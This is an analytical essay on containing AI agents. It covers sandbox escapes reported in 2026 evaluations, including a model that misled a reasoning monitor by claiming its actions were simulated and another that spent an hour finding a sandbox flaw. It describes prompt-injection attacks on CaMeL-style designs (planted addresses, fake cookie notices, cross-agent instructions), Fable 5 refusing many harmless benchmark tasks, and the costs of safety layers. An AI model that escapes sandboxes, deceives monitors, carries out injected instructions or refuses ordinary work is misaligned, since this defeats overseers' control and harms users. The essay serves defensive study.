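Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that agents reached outside systems in several evaluations in 2026, some through misconfiguration and some through software flaws. Anthropic also runs a test called Siren, which uses deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest Claude models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

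Siren's scenarios are designed to tempt the models, and the models ran without the safeguards of the released products, so these figures don't estimate how often escapes happen in normal use. They do indicate that a flawed sandbox loses much of its independence from the model. Whether the model would misuse what lies outside matters only if the boundary has a gap, but safety then depends on behavior that can change with each release.

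A restriction can stop working even if it hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could finish a part of its work that earlier models had given up on. The flaw may well have been there all along, and the sandbox had seemed adequate because no model had kept looking for long enough.

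OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this kind of behavior. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

The number of runs matters as well as the model's ability. If a model gets out in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one escape in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

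Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs in July. If an old model escaped once in ten million runs on average, the chance of at least one escape in 141,000 runs would be about 1.4%. For a new model that escaped once in 100,000 runs, it would be about 76%. A test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly show no difference between the two. Escapes may also come in clusters, because real runs are not fully independent and a flaw found in one run can usually be exploited in others.

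The standard components that have a good record at Anthropic had survived attacks by people and earlier models. In October 2026, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the results. Years without a successful attack are good evidence that a component can withstand the attackers of those years, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a model that is better at finding flaws.

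### What the companies changed

Anthropic concluded that it needed several layers of protection but had relied largely on one, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity evaluations and built a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk evaluations to stronger isolation and, as part of a broader security effort that began in April, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

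Outside organizations that test its unreleased models now have to follow similar rules. Cybersecurity evaluations should run without internet access unless they need it, and the tester should verify this before each one. The tester should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection. This check is specific to the model, so the tester has to repeat it when the model is replaced.

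Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead the model to doubt that the systems it finds are real. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

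Clear instructions can greatly reduce how often models reach outside the sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that simple measures of this kind cut the rate by up to 96%. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules cut it by at least 68% for every model. With auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses added, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. But the instructions don't close the gap in the sandbox, and their effect depends on whether the model follows them.

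OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and announced new security protocols (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It paused again after September 20, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment and, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the mechanism for stopping it failed. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on a frontier model.

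OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's current containment measures. Frontier training has no live internet access. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Removing the internet connection is probably the change that depends least on the model, because it takes away many possible exits at once. Continual testing addresses capability dependence directly, because the testers improve as the models do. This gives OpenAI a chance to fix a flaw before a model in training finds it, though testing can still miss flaws.

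The 35 seconds start with the order to halt, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. An agent may also have started a program that keeps running after the model's output stops. The halt limits how long an incident can continue, and works best with a monitor that raises the alarm quickly.

These measures apply to research, where a company can supply offline copies of what the model needs. Customers often want an agent because it can search the web, send email or update a shared document. Cutting the connection would remove much of the product's value for them, so they still depend on allowlists and on checks of what passes through.

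### Whether sandboxing is enough

The cryptographer Matthew Green presents his post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) mainly as an attempt to referee other people's arguments, but he also criticizes OpenAI's handling of its containment failures. A team at OpenAI noticed a warning sign in late May, but the company didn't act until early July. It then rebuilt the affected machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

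This history supports the common reply to worries about sandboxes that configuring them correctly and promptly installing fixes for known flaws would be enough. On this view, the failures of 2026 were ordinary, avoidable security mistakes. Anthropic's evidence also supports this reply. The company examined four incidents, all in environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and believes that none would have occurred if the isolation had been in place as intended. When it reviewed recent evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox software, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach forbidden outside systems.

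Based on Anthropic's incidents, the security company Sophos recommends assuming that an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until its containment is shown to prevent this. The rule is easy to follow and works with any model.

Patching, however, only fixes flaws that someone has found. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a flaw that was unknown at the time, so no patch existed. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a researcher who tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because such a machine has too many features that could contain a flaw, including even the ability to show a display.

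The reply is therefore right about most of the known incidents but too optimistic about stronger models. The best argument for it is that developers can use those models to find flaws first, as OpenAI now does, and can remove features that the agent doesn't need. This depends on developers searching harder than the agents do and fixing what they find before the next model arrives. A small company that installs a standard virtual machine can't run such a search, so it has to rely on the software's makers and install their fixes quickly.

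Anthropic doesn't treat isolation as sufficient, and its tests suggest that other layers can cover some of the gaps. The models in its incidents ran without the safeguards of released products, as is normal in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that auto mode would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it was misled by the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

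Green also describes a problem that patching may not solve. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared resource, and that these instructions changed the other agents' behavior. Personal agents similarly share email, chat channels and documents. Green argues that this creates the conditions for a worm, an attack that spreads from one agent to the next. Such an attack could work even if every sandbox were free of flaws and every message used an approved channel, because the harm would come from the text the agents read.

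## Designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions

Developers can also build an agent so that the text it reads has no influence over which actions it can take. Most agents put the user's request and the contents of emails or web pages into the same prompt. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known way to make a language model reliably follow instructions in one part of its prompt and ignore those in another. Some designs avoid this problem by not showing outside text to the model that chooses the actions.

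*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the rule behind such designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow the rule to different degrees. In the simplest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A customer-service agent of this kind can send someone a link to their last order, but it can't look at the order and decide what to do next.

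A more flexible design has the model write a program for each request. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL consists of two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The second model, the reader, extracts information from untrusted text and has no tools.

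Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. A simplified version of the planner's program is:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
filename = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(filename)
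send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner never receives the notes, the address or the document. It writes the whole program before the interpreter opens any of them.

As the program runs, the interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these tags sources and readers. A value derived from other values inherits their tags, so the interpreter marks the address as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call. A policy for email might require the recipient to be a known contact who may read the attachment.

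### What a planted instruction can change

If an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the agent to delete the user's files, the line may mislead the reader, but the reader has no tools and the program has no step that deletes anything. At worst, the reader returns a wrong address or file name.

A cleverer attacker writes in the notes that Bob's address has changed and gives an address the attacker controls. The reader model returns this address, and the program's last step would send the document there. Willison's 2023 design separated the two models but had no tags, so it would have allowed this. CaMeL's policy stops the email or asks the user, because the address came from the notes and is not a known contact. The policy does not need to detect that the planted line is an attack. It would also stop a legitimate email if Bob's real address were missing from the user's contacts.

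The attacker could change the file name instead. The policy can block the email if Bob isn't allowed to read that file, but otherwise Bob receives the wrong document. An attacker can also tamper with text that the program passes along. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who plants text in the calendar can't add a second email or change the recipient, but can rewrite the entire message.

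### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent makes only tool calls that its program provides for, and that outside text has no part in writing the program. If P is the program and x is any outside text, then

P = planner(user's request, tool descriptions)

calls made after reading x ∈ paths through P, for every x.

Neither line depends on how well a model resists planted instructions, so an operator can replace both models and keep the guarantee. The second guarantee is that every tool call complies with the policies, which limits what an attacker can do by changing values.

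Both guarantees depend on assumptions. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so if a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, that text goes directly to the planner. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests screening requests first, but a screen can miss attacks. CaMeL also trusts the output of some tools, and its interpreter must track every value correctly.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in that tracking. The interpreter tags a variable when a step changes it, but not when a secret value causes the step to be skipped. A program could use this to reveal whether an account balance is above some amount. Outside text doesn't reach the planner, so an attacker can't insert such a program directly, but a careless or untrustworthy planner could write one. Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter, with a computer-checked proof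 that rules out this type of leak.

The planner can also write a program that lets untrusted text determine which tool runs. One test task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to select the branch. Every call followed a path through the program, yet an attacker who controlled the file could pick the tool. With the policies turned off, one attack succeeded this way with each of the two models tested. A more capable planner might find such solutions more often, so upgrading the planner could weaken the protection even though control-flow integrity still holds.

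Agents that operate a computer screen have a similar weakness, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls branch steering. Programs for browsing the web usually include a step that closes cookie notices. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so that the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website. Policies against this are hard to write because a click at certain coordinates can do anything from closing a notice to deleting data. Attacks also got past both kinds of cross-check that the team tried on the reader's reports.

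### Agents that give work to other agents

Control-flow integrity can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with a main agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

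The attack did not change the programs of the main agent and the database agent. But the main agent included the summary in its instruction to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole text as a trusted request. The planner wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the data to the attacker.

Some new models, such as Claude Opus 5, delegate more work than their predecessors. A company that divides a product's work among several agents to take advantage of this can lose the guarantee even if it doesn't change CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never gets the data.

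### Results with newer models

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its original evaluation on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and tested five models with no policies in place. The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded and the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack.

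| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model, consistent with the guarantee. When each agent used ordinary CaMeL instead, 0.5% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all by passing from one agent to another.

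The share of tasks completed depended heavily on the model. Without CaMeL, GPT-4.1 was 8 points behind GPT-5.5, but with multi-CaMeL it was 41 points behind. A model's ordinary benchmark score is therefore a poor predictor of its usefulness in this design. Fable 5's low scores came from refusing many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with multi-CaMeL.

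Stronger models' scores generally drop less, but not always. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 8 points lower with multi-CaMeL and Fable 5 about 20 points lower, although the two had scored almost the same without it. GPT-4.1 scored 33 points lower.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL in this test lowered task completion by about 21 points with no measurable gain in security. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model tested. Whether CaMeL is worth using with a strong model therefore depends on how much an operator expects attackers to improve.

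### Why tasks fail

Many tasks fail because the planner has to write the whole program before any data comes in. CaMeL can take only the steps its planner anticipated, so it can't add a step after an unexpected result as an ordinary agent can. In some AssetOpsBench runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the main agent's program continued as if nothing was wrong. The planner also needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions, which an operator would need to do once for each tool.

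Better planners can reduce these losses. Foerster and colleagues tried three models for reading the screen on the same 60 tasks, and the agent completed between 65% and 68% of them within five attempts. Changing the planner mattered much more. Of nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed the most, with 12, followed by Grok-4 with 10. An operator can therefore expect a new planner to change the agent's usefulness more than a new screen-reading model would.

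Operating a screen is still much harder for this design than calling tools. The programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for many possible screens. Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They gave the protected agent five attempts at each of the 109 tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, and it completed 57% of them at least once, but only 28% on the first attempt.

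Policies cause other failures, which a better model may not fix. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each.

| Model | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Both models got the same score, which suggests that the policies limited it. Some tasks require actions that the policies forbid, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file. With only 16 tasks, the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

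The policies blocked all 588 attacks in the runs that finished. Without the policies, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool the planner would have no reason to include, so the structure alone should normally stop it. The policies matter for the remaining third, where the program already contains the tool the attacker wants.

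Garby and colleagues recovered many of the lost tasks by letting the planner endorse a value, which means marking it as acceptable for a particular use before any outside text arrives. Their agent completed 36 of 48 tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user told the agent to pay whatever a file said. No tracking system can stop such an attack without blocking the task, because the user has asked the agent to trust the file.

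### The cost in tokens

Foerster and colleagues found that agents that operate a screen used 1.88 times as many tokens with CaMeL as without protection. Adding a cross-check by other models raised this to 6.57 times. These figures don't include the extra attempts needed to reach the 57% result.

Token use also depends on how often the planner runs. FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, calls the planner after every step and sends it the full history each time. In the same tests, FIDES completed about as many tasks as CaMeL but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

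The reader's task is easier than the planner's, so an operator can use a smaller and cheaper model as the reader. Willison notes that the reader could run on the user's own computer. The company providing the planner would then never receive the user's private documents.

### What products have adopted

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental option in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. By default, the main model receives only a reference to untrusted text, and a second model without tools processes the text.

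Developers can also let the main model read untrusted text and rely on the labels. In Microsoft's example, a bug report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. If the model obeys and reads the file, the software labels everything in the run as private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks the user. This protection works with any model, but the labels can be too cautious. After the agent reads one untrusted report, the whole run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the text.

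Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which covers only some tools so far.

Google's Chrome browser applies the idea less fully. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that checks each action the main planner proposes. This checker receives no unfiltered web content, much as Claude Code's auto mode withholds file contents from its classifier. Google says CaMeL partly inspired the design. But the planner still reads web pages, so a page can influence which actions it proposes, and safety depends on the checker rejecting the bad ones.

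### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that people have to write the system's policies and keep them up to date. A large company may have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller warn that separate policies for each will become inconsistent and hard to check. *SPA* (2026) notes that when a design has detailed rules for each tool, its guarantees hold only if every rule is correct and complete.

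For each new tool connected to Microsoft's experimental software, a developer has to describe the tool's output, write a function that labels that output, and write or choose a policy. For 200 tools, that means up to 600 items to maintain.

Developers can share much of this work. Tallam and Miller recommend reusable rules, with stricter checks for riskier actions, so a bank transfer would need strong approval but reading a calendar would need little checking. Microsoft suggests deriving policies from descriptions that many tools already have. For example, an agent could always use a tool marked as read-only that has no contact with outside systems, but would need the user's approval for one marked as destructive. This saves effort, but a wrong description would produce a wrong policy.

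Some rules cover a whole task and are hard to express as a check on one tool call. For example, a company might require its agent to close or escalate every security incident before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues check such rules by analyzing the planner's program before it runs. If the program could break a rule, their software finds a sequence of steps that would break it and sends that sequence to the planner so it can repair the program.

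Operators can also start without any policies, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did, and still have control-flow integrity, but they would have no protection against changed values, such as a false address for Bob.

Policies describe tools and data, so an operator can keep them when the model changes. They need revision when the tools change, which often happens when the model does. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. An operator who adds a web browser for a new model and forgets to label the browser's output would therefore let outside text past the checks. Microsoft is considering treating unlabeled data as untrusted by default.

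## The argument that outside layers outlast the model, premise by premise

CaMeL's policies can stay in place when the model changes. The case for working on outside layers in general extends this to classifiers, monitors, permission systems and sandboxes. It has four premises:

1. These layers touch the model only through its interface.
2. Interfaces change more slowly than models.
3. A safety level measured with the old model holds with the new one.
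4. Adapting a layer costs less than redoing work tied to one model.

If all four premises are true, a month of work on an outside layer protects users for longer than a month of work on one model's safety training.

Several writers have defended parts of this argument. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that retraining a large model for each new safety problem is increasingly costly and may harm its other abilities, whereas developers can update outside safeguards without changing the model. Others make a similar point about agents in general. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* says that most of the "actual leverage" lies in the software around the model. TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026) calls the model "merely a component" and says that a company's advantage comes from that software.

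On the other side, *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) concludes that "no fixed harness fits every deployment", because a defense strict enough for one model blocks too much useful work by another. *The Scaffolding Audit* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, argues that every model release makes part of the surrounding code useless.

### Layers that are models themselves

Many safety layers run on a second model, which can change or disappear independently of the main model. For example, Anthropic moved auto mode's classifier to Sonnet 5.

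Perspective API is the clearest case of a layer about to disappear. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered this free classifier since 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. Newspapers used it to screen readers' comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run until December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users who have to move. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool".

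Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, lasted more than nine years, while Claude Opus 4 lasted thirteen months, so a safety layer can outlive many models. But the classifier changed during that time. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or a list of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking.

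An operator who used Perspective to compare an old model with its replacement could therefore have mistaken a change in the filter for a change in the model. An operator can avoid this by keeping some of the old model's answers and rescoring them on the same day as the new model's. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, and an operator could score the same texts with a substitute classifier to see how it differs from Perspective.

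The substitute may be replaced sooner than Perspective was. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, users discussed switching to general-purpose language models. One complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough, and another replied that it was already "several versions behind". An operator who runs a downloaded guard model isn't forced to change it, but has to notice without a provider's help when it is outdated.

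Some layers run on the model they guard, as Qwen Code's reviewer does by default, so they change when the model does. Li and colleagues built safety harnesses, which are sets of written rules and program code that check an agent's actions. When a harness used a language model as a judge, the judge was a copy of the agent's own model, so it could recognize only the attacks that the agent's model could recognize. Only two of the fifteen harnesses in their main experiment kept a judge that looked for planted instructions in text, and both protected Sonnet 4.6, the model that resisted attacks best.

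### How fast interfaces change

Plain text has been a very stable interface. Jigsaw built Perspective for comments written by people, and researchers later used it on language models' answers without changing the format. But it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation did not mention. That is enough for many reader comments, but it would leave five sixths of a 3,000-character answer unchecked.

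The move from chat to agents was a much larger change, because a tool call can do harm without containing any harmful text. Guards built for chat did badly on records of agent activity. Customers' access to Claude's reasoning also narrowed twice in sixteen months.

Interfaces do change less often than models, since Anthropic released many more than two models in those sixteen months. But that lower rate is little help to an operator whose monitor has worked with five models in a row and loses its input with the sixth. Interface changes also tend to arrive with new models, when the operator is already handling other differences.

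Layers depend on different interfaces. A sandbox relies on the operating system's rules for files and networks, which are older than language models and change slowly. Checks on what an action does can also carry over to new tools. Li and colleagues developed a harness on AgentDojo's tasks, then used it unchanged on a second benchmark with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tools that were new to it. No attack succeeded on either benchmark with the harness, while 12.8% of the attacks on the second benchmark succeeded without it. The agents completed 75.0% of the second benchmark's tasks, about the same as without any defense (73.3%). The attacks were fixed in advance, so attackers who studied the harness might have succeeded.

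A small detail of the code can remove this advantage. One harness from another experiment had a privacy rule that applied only to tools named `query_customer` and `query_account`. If a company renamed those tools during an upgrade, the rule would stop working without an error message.

### Whether the old safety level still holds

Li and colleagues also tested fixed defenses on five models, using agents that managed files, handled finances and worked in telephone customer service. They tested each model on 210 attacks and 90 ordinary tasks. Half of the attacks were in the user's own request, and half were planted in material the agent read. One defense, Progent, writes a policy for each request that allows only the access the task needs, then enforces it on every tool call. The table compares Progent with harnesses that Li and colleagues tailored to each model and type of work, with percentages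 averaged over the three types of work.

| Guarded model | Attacks that succeed: no defense | Progent | Tailored | Tasks completed: no defense | Progent | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 84.5% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| GLM-5 | 39.5% | 16.7% | 8.1% | 82.0% | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 71.1% | 44.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 57.6% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 78.9% |
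| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 71.0% | 11.9% | 21.9% | 91.1% | 54.4% | 82.2% |

An operator who wanted at most 5% of attacks to succeed, and who had tested Progent only with Sonnet 4.6, would have wrongly expected the other four models to meet that limit. But these switches are between different companies' models, and Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most resistant. Upgrading within one model family usually changes resistance less, and often increases it.

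The tailored harnesses stopped about as many attacks as Progent on average, and fewer with DeepSeek. Their main advantage was that agents completed 80% of ordinary tasks instead of 56%. Since Li and colleagues tailored each harness to the type of work as well as the model, some of that gain would probably remain after the model was replaced. Parts of the harnesses were the same for all five models. Every finance harness kept a record of trades to catch combinations that would drain an account, and every customer-service harness limited which accounts the agent could act on.

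Under AI developers' own rules, safeguards that were sufficient for an old model may not be sufficient for a new one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies set capability thresholds. When a new model crosses such a threshold, the developer has to meet stricter requirements, even if the existing safeguards work as well as before.

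OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds Safeguards Reports, which cover how the company designs its safeguards and verifies that they work. An internal advisory group reviews these reports and the ones on the model's capabilities, then advises whether the model is safe enough to release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

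In November, OpenAI described three stages in a model's life: research, use by employees and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. Before employees get the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and studies the alerts from employees' use, and outside parties test the protections against misuse. Some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, were not ready to pass on schedule, so OpenAI held them back. Under this system, OpenAI has to retest even an unchanged monitor with each new model.

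Some evidence carries over to a new model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on "model-independent information" such as outside research, as well as on tests of the model. Records of past failures are useful too. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI tested its revised safeguards for a long-running model by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The complete safety argument is harder to reuse. OpenAI writes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

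A company that rents a model has to arrange its own retesting of the layers it adds. To be 95% confident that a layer fails against less than a fraction ε of attacks, the company needs about 3/ε independent tests in a row without a failure, or about 300 tests for a limit of 1% and 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. It can reuse the test cases for the next model but has to run them again and check the results.

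### What adapting a layer costs

Suppose that building a layer takes B weeks, and that adapting and retesting it takes a weeks at each replacement. Work tied to one model takes w weeks for every model. After n replacements, the totals are

layer: B + n × a

work tied to the model: (n + 1) × w.

With invented values of 10 weeks for B, 3 for a and 5 for w, the layer takes more total work than the alternative until the third replacement, when the layer has taken 19 weeks and the alternative 20. If the model is replaced every ten weeks, the layer starts to save work after thirty weeks. If an interface change forces a complete rebuild at every second replacement, the layer never saves work. The argument therefore needs the second premise, that interfaces change slowly, as well as the fourth, that adapting is cheaper.

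Few figures have been reported. Anthropic began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 "a few weeks" before the model's release, and says it spends time on this before every release. The tuning covers the whole product, including the length of answers, so safety is only part of it. But with releases about ten weeks apart, a few weeks of preparation is work that has to be repeated often.

Automation can keep computing costs low. Li and colleagues recorded $329 for running the guarded models in their study, although their records leave out some charges. The AI models that designed and reviewed the harnesses also produced 10 million tokens and read 30 million new ones, which would cost about $400 at Opus 5's prices. They reread another 2.6 billion tokens of stored context, which would cost about $1,300 at a 90% discount. The study covered fifteen combinations of model and type of work, plus other experiments,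 so one harness probably cost a few hundred dollars at most. Someone also has to prepare 60 training tasks for each type of work, but a company can reuse them with its next model.

A separate checker may also be easier to adjust than the model itself. Anthropic describes a web design experiment in which an engineer found it "far more tractable" to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the model criticize its own work. Web design is not a safety task, but a model that checks its own work may be too lenient in safety tasks as well.

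A company that rents its model can usually only adapt the layer, because it has no access to the weights. The choice is less clear for a developer, which has to give each new model some safety training anyway because classifiers cover only certain subjects. The developer therefore needs to compare the cost of extra training with the cost of extra work on the layer.

### Code that a better model makes unnecessary

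Engineers often add code to compensate for a model's weaknesses, then find that the next model doesn't need it. According to a post on tianpan.co, reading and checking the model's output used to take up 20% to 30% of the code that connected a model to a product. Once models could return data in a guaranteed format, new products needed almost none of that checking code. In older products it kept running without errors, so nothing prompted anyone to delete it.

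Claude Fast's *The New Rules of Context Engineering for the Claude 5 Family* reports that in July 2026, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. Claude Fast, which sells add-ons for Claude Code, then cut its own agent instructions from 8,798 lines to 664.

Some safety code probably works the same way, and effort spent on that code won't last. For example, a reminder that text from a web page is not an instruction helps only a model that confuses the two. Li and colleagues' search added a general safety instruction to one harness and later removed it, because it stopped no additional attacks and reduced completed tasks by 10 percentage points. Their version of CaMeL cut the success rate of planted instructions against Sonnet 4.6 from 7.6% to 3.8%, but it cut completed tasks from 84.5% to 63.3%, so many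 operators would reasonably drop it for that model.

Other safety code limits what the agent is allowed to do, and a company would want those limits however good the model is. Banks restrict which accounts employees can access, even competent ones, because someone can deceive an employee or steal a password. The same reasoning applies to a sandbox's network limits or a cap on refunds. A more capable model makes such limits more important, since it can do more damage if someone misuses it.

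Removing safety code is also harder to test. A team can delete half of a system prompt, run a few hundred coding tasks and see whether the agent still works. Those tasks would almost certainly not show that the rate of a harmful action had risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Operators therefore have good reason to keep a low-overhead limit that seems unnecessary, and to demand much stronger evidence before removing it than before removing a formatting check.

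### Layers that adjust themselves

If layers need adjusting for each model, automating the adjustment may be part of the answer. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, December 2025) describes a simple attempt at this. Abdulkadir put a classifier and four safety instructions around Mistral-7B, a small open model whose weights stayed fixed. Each instruction could be on or off, and the classifier could be off or use one of two thresholds, which gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 possible settings.

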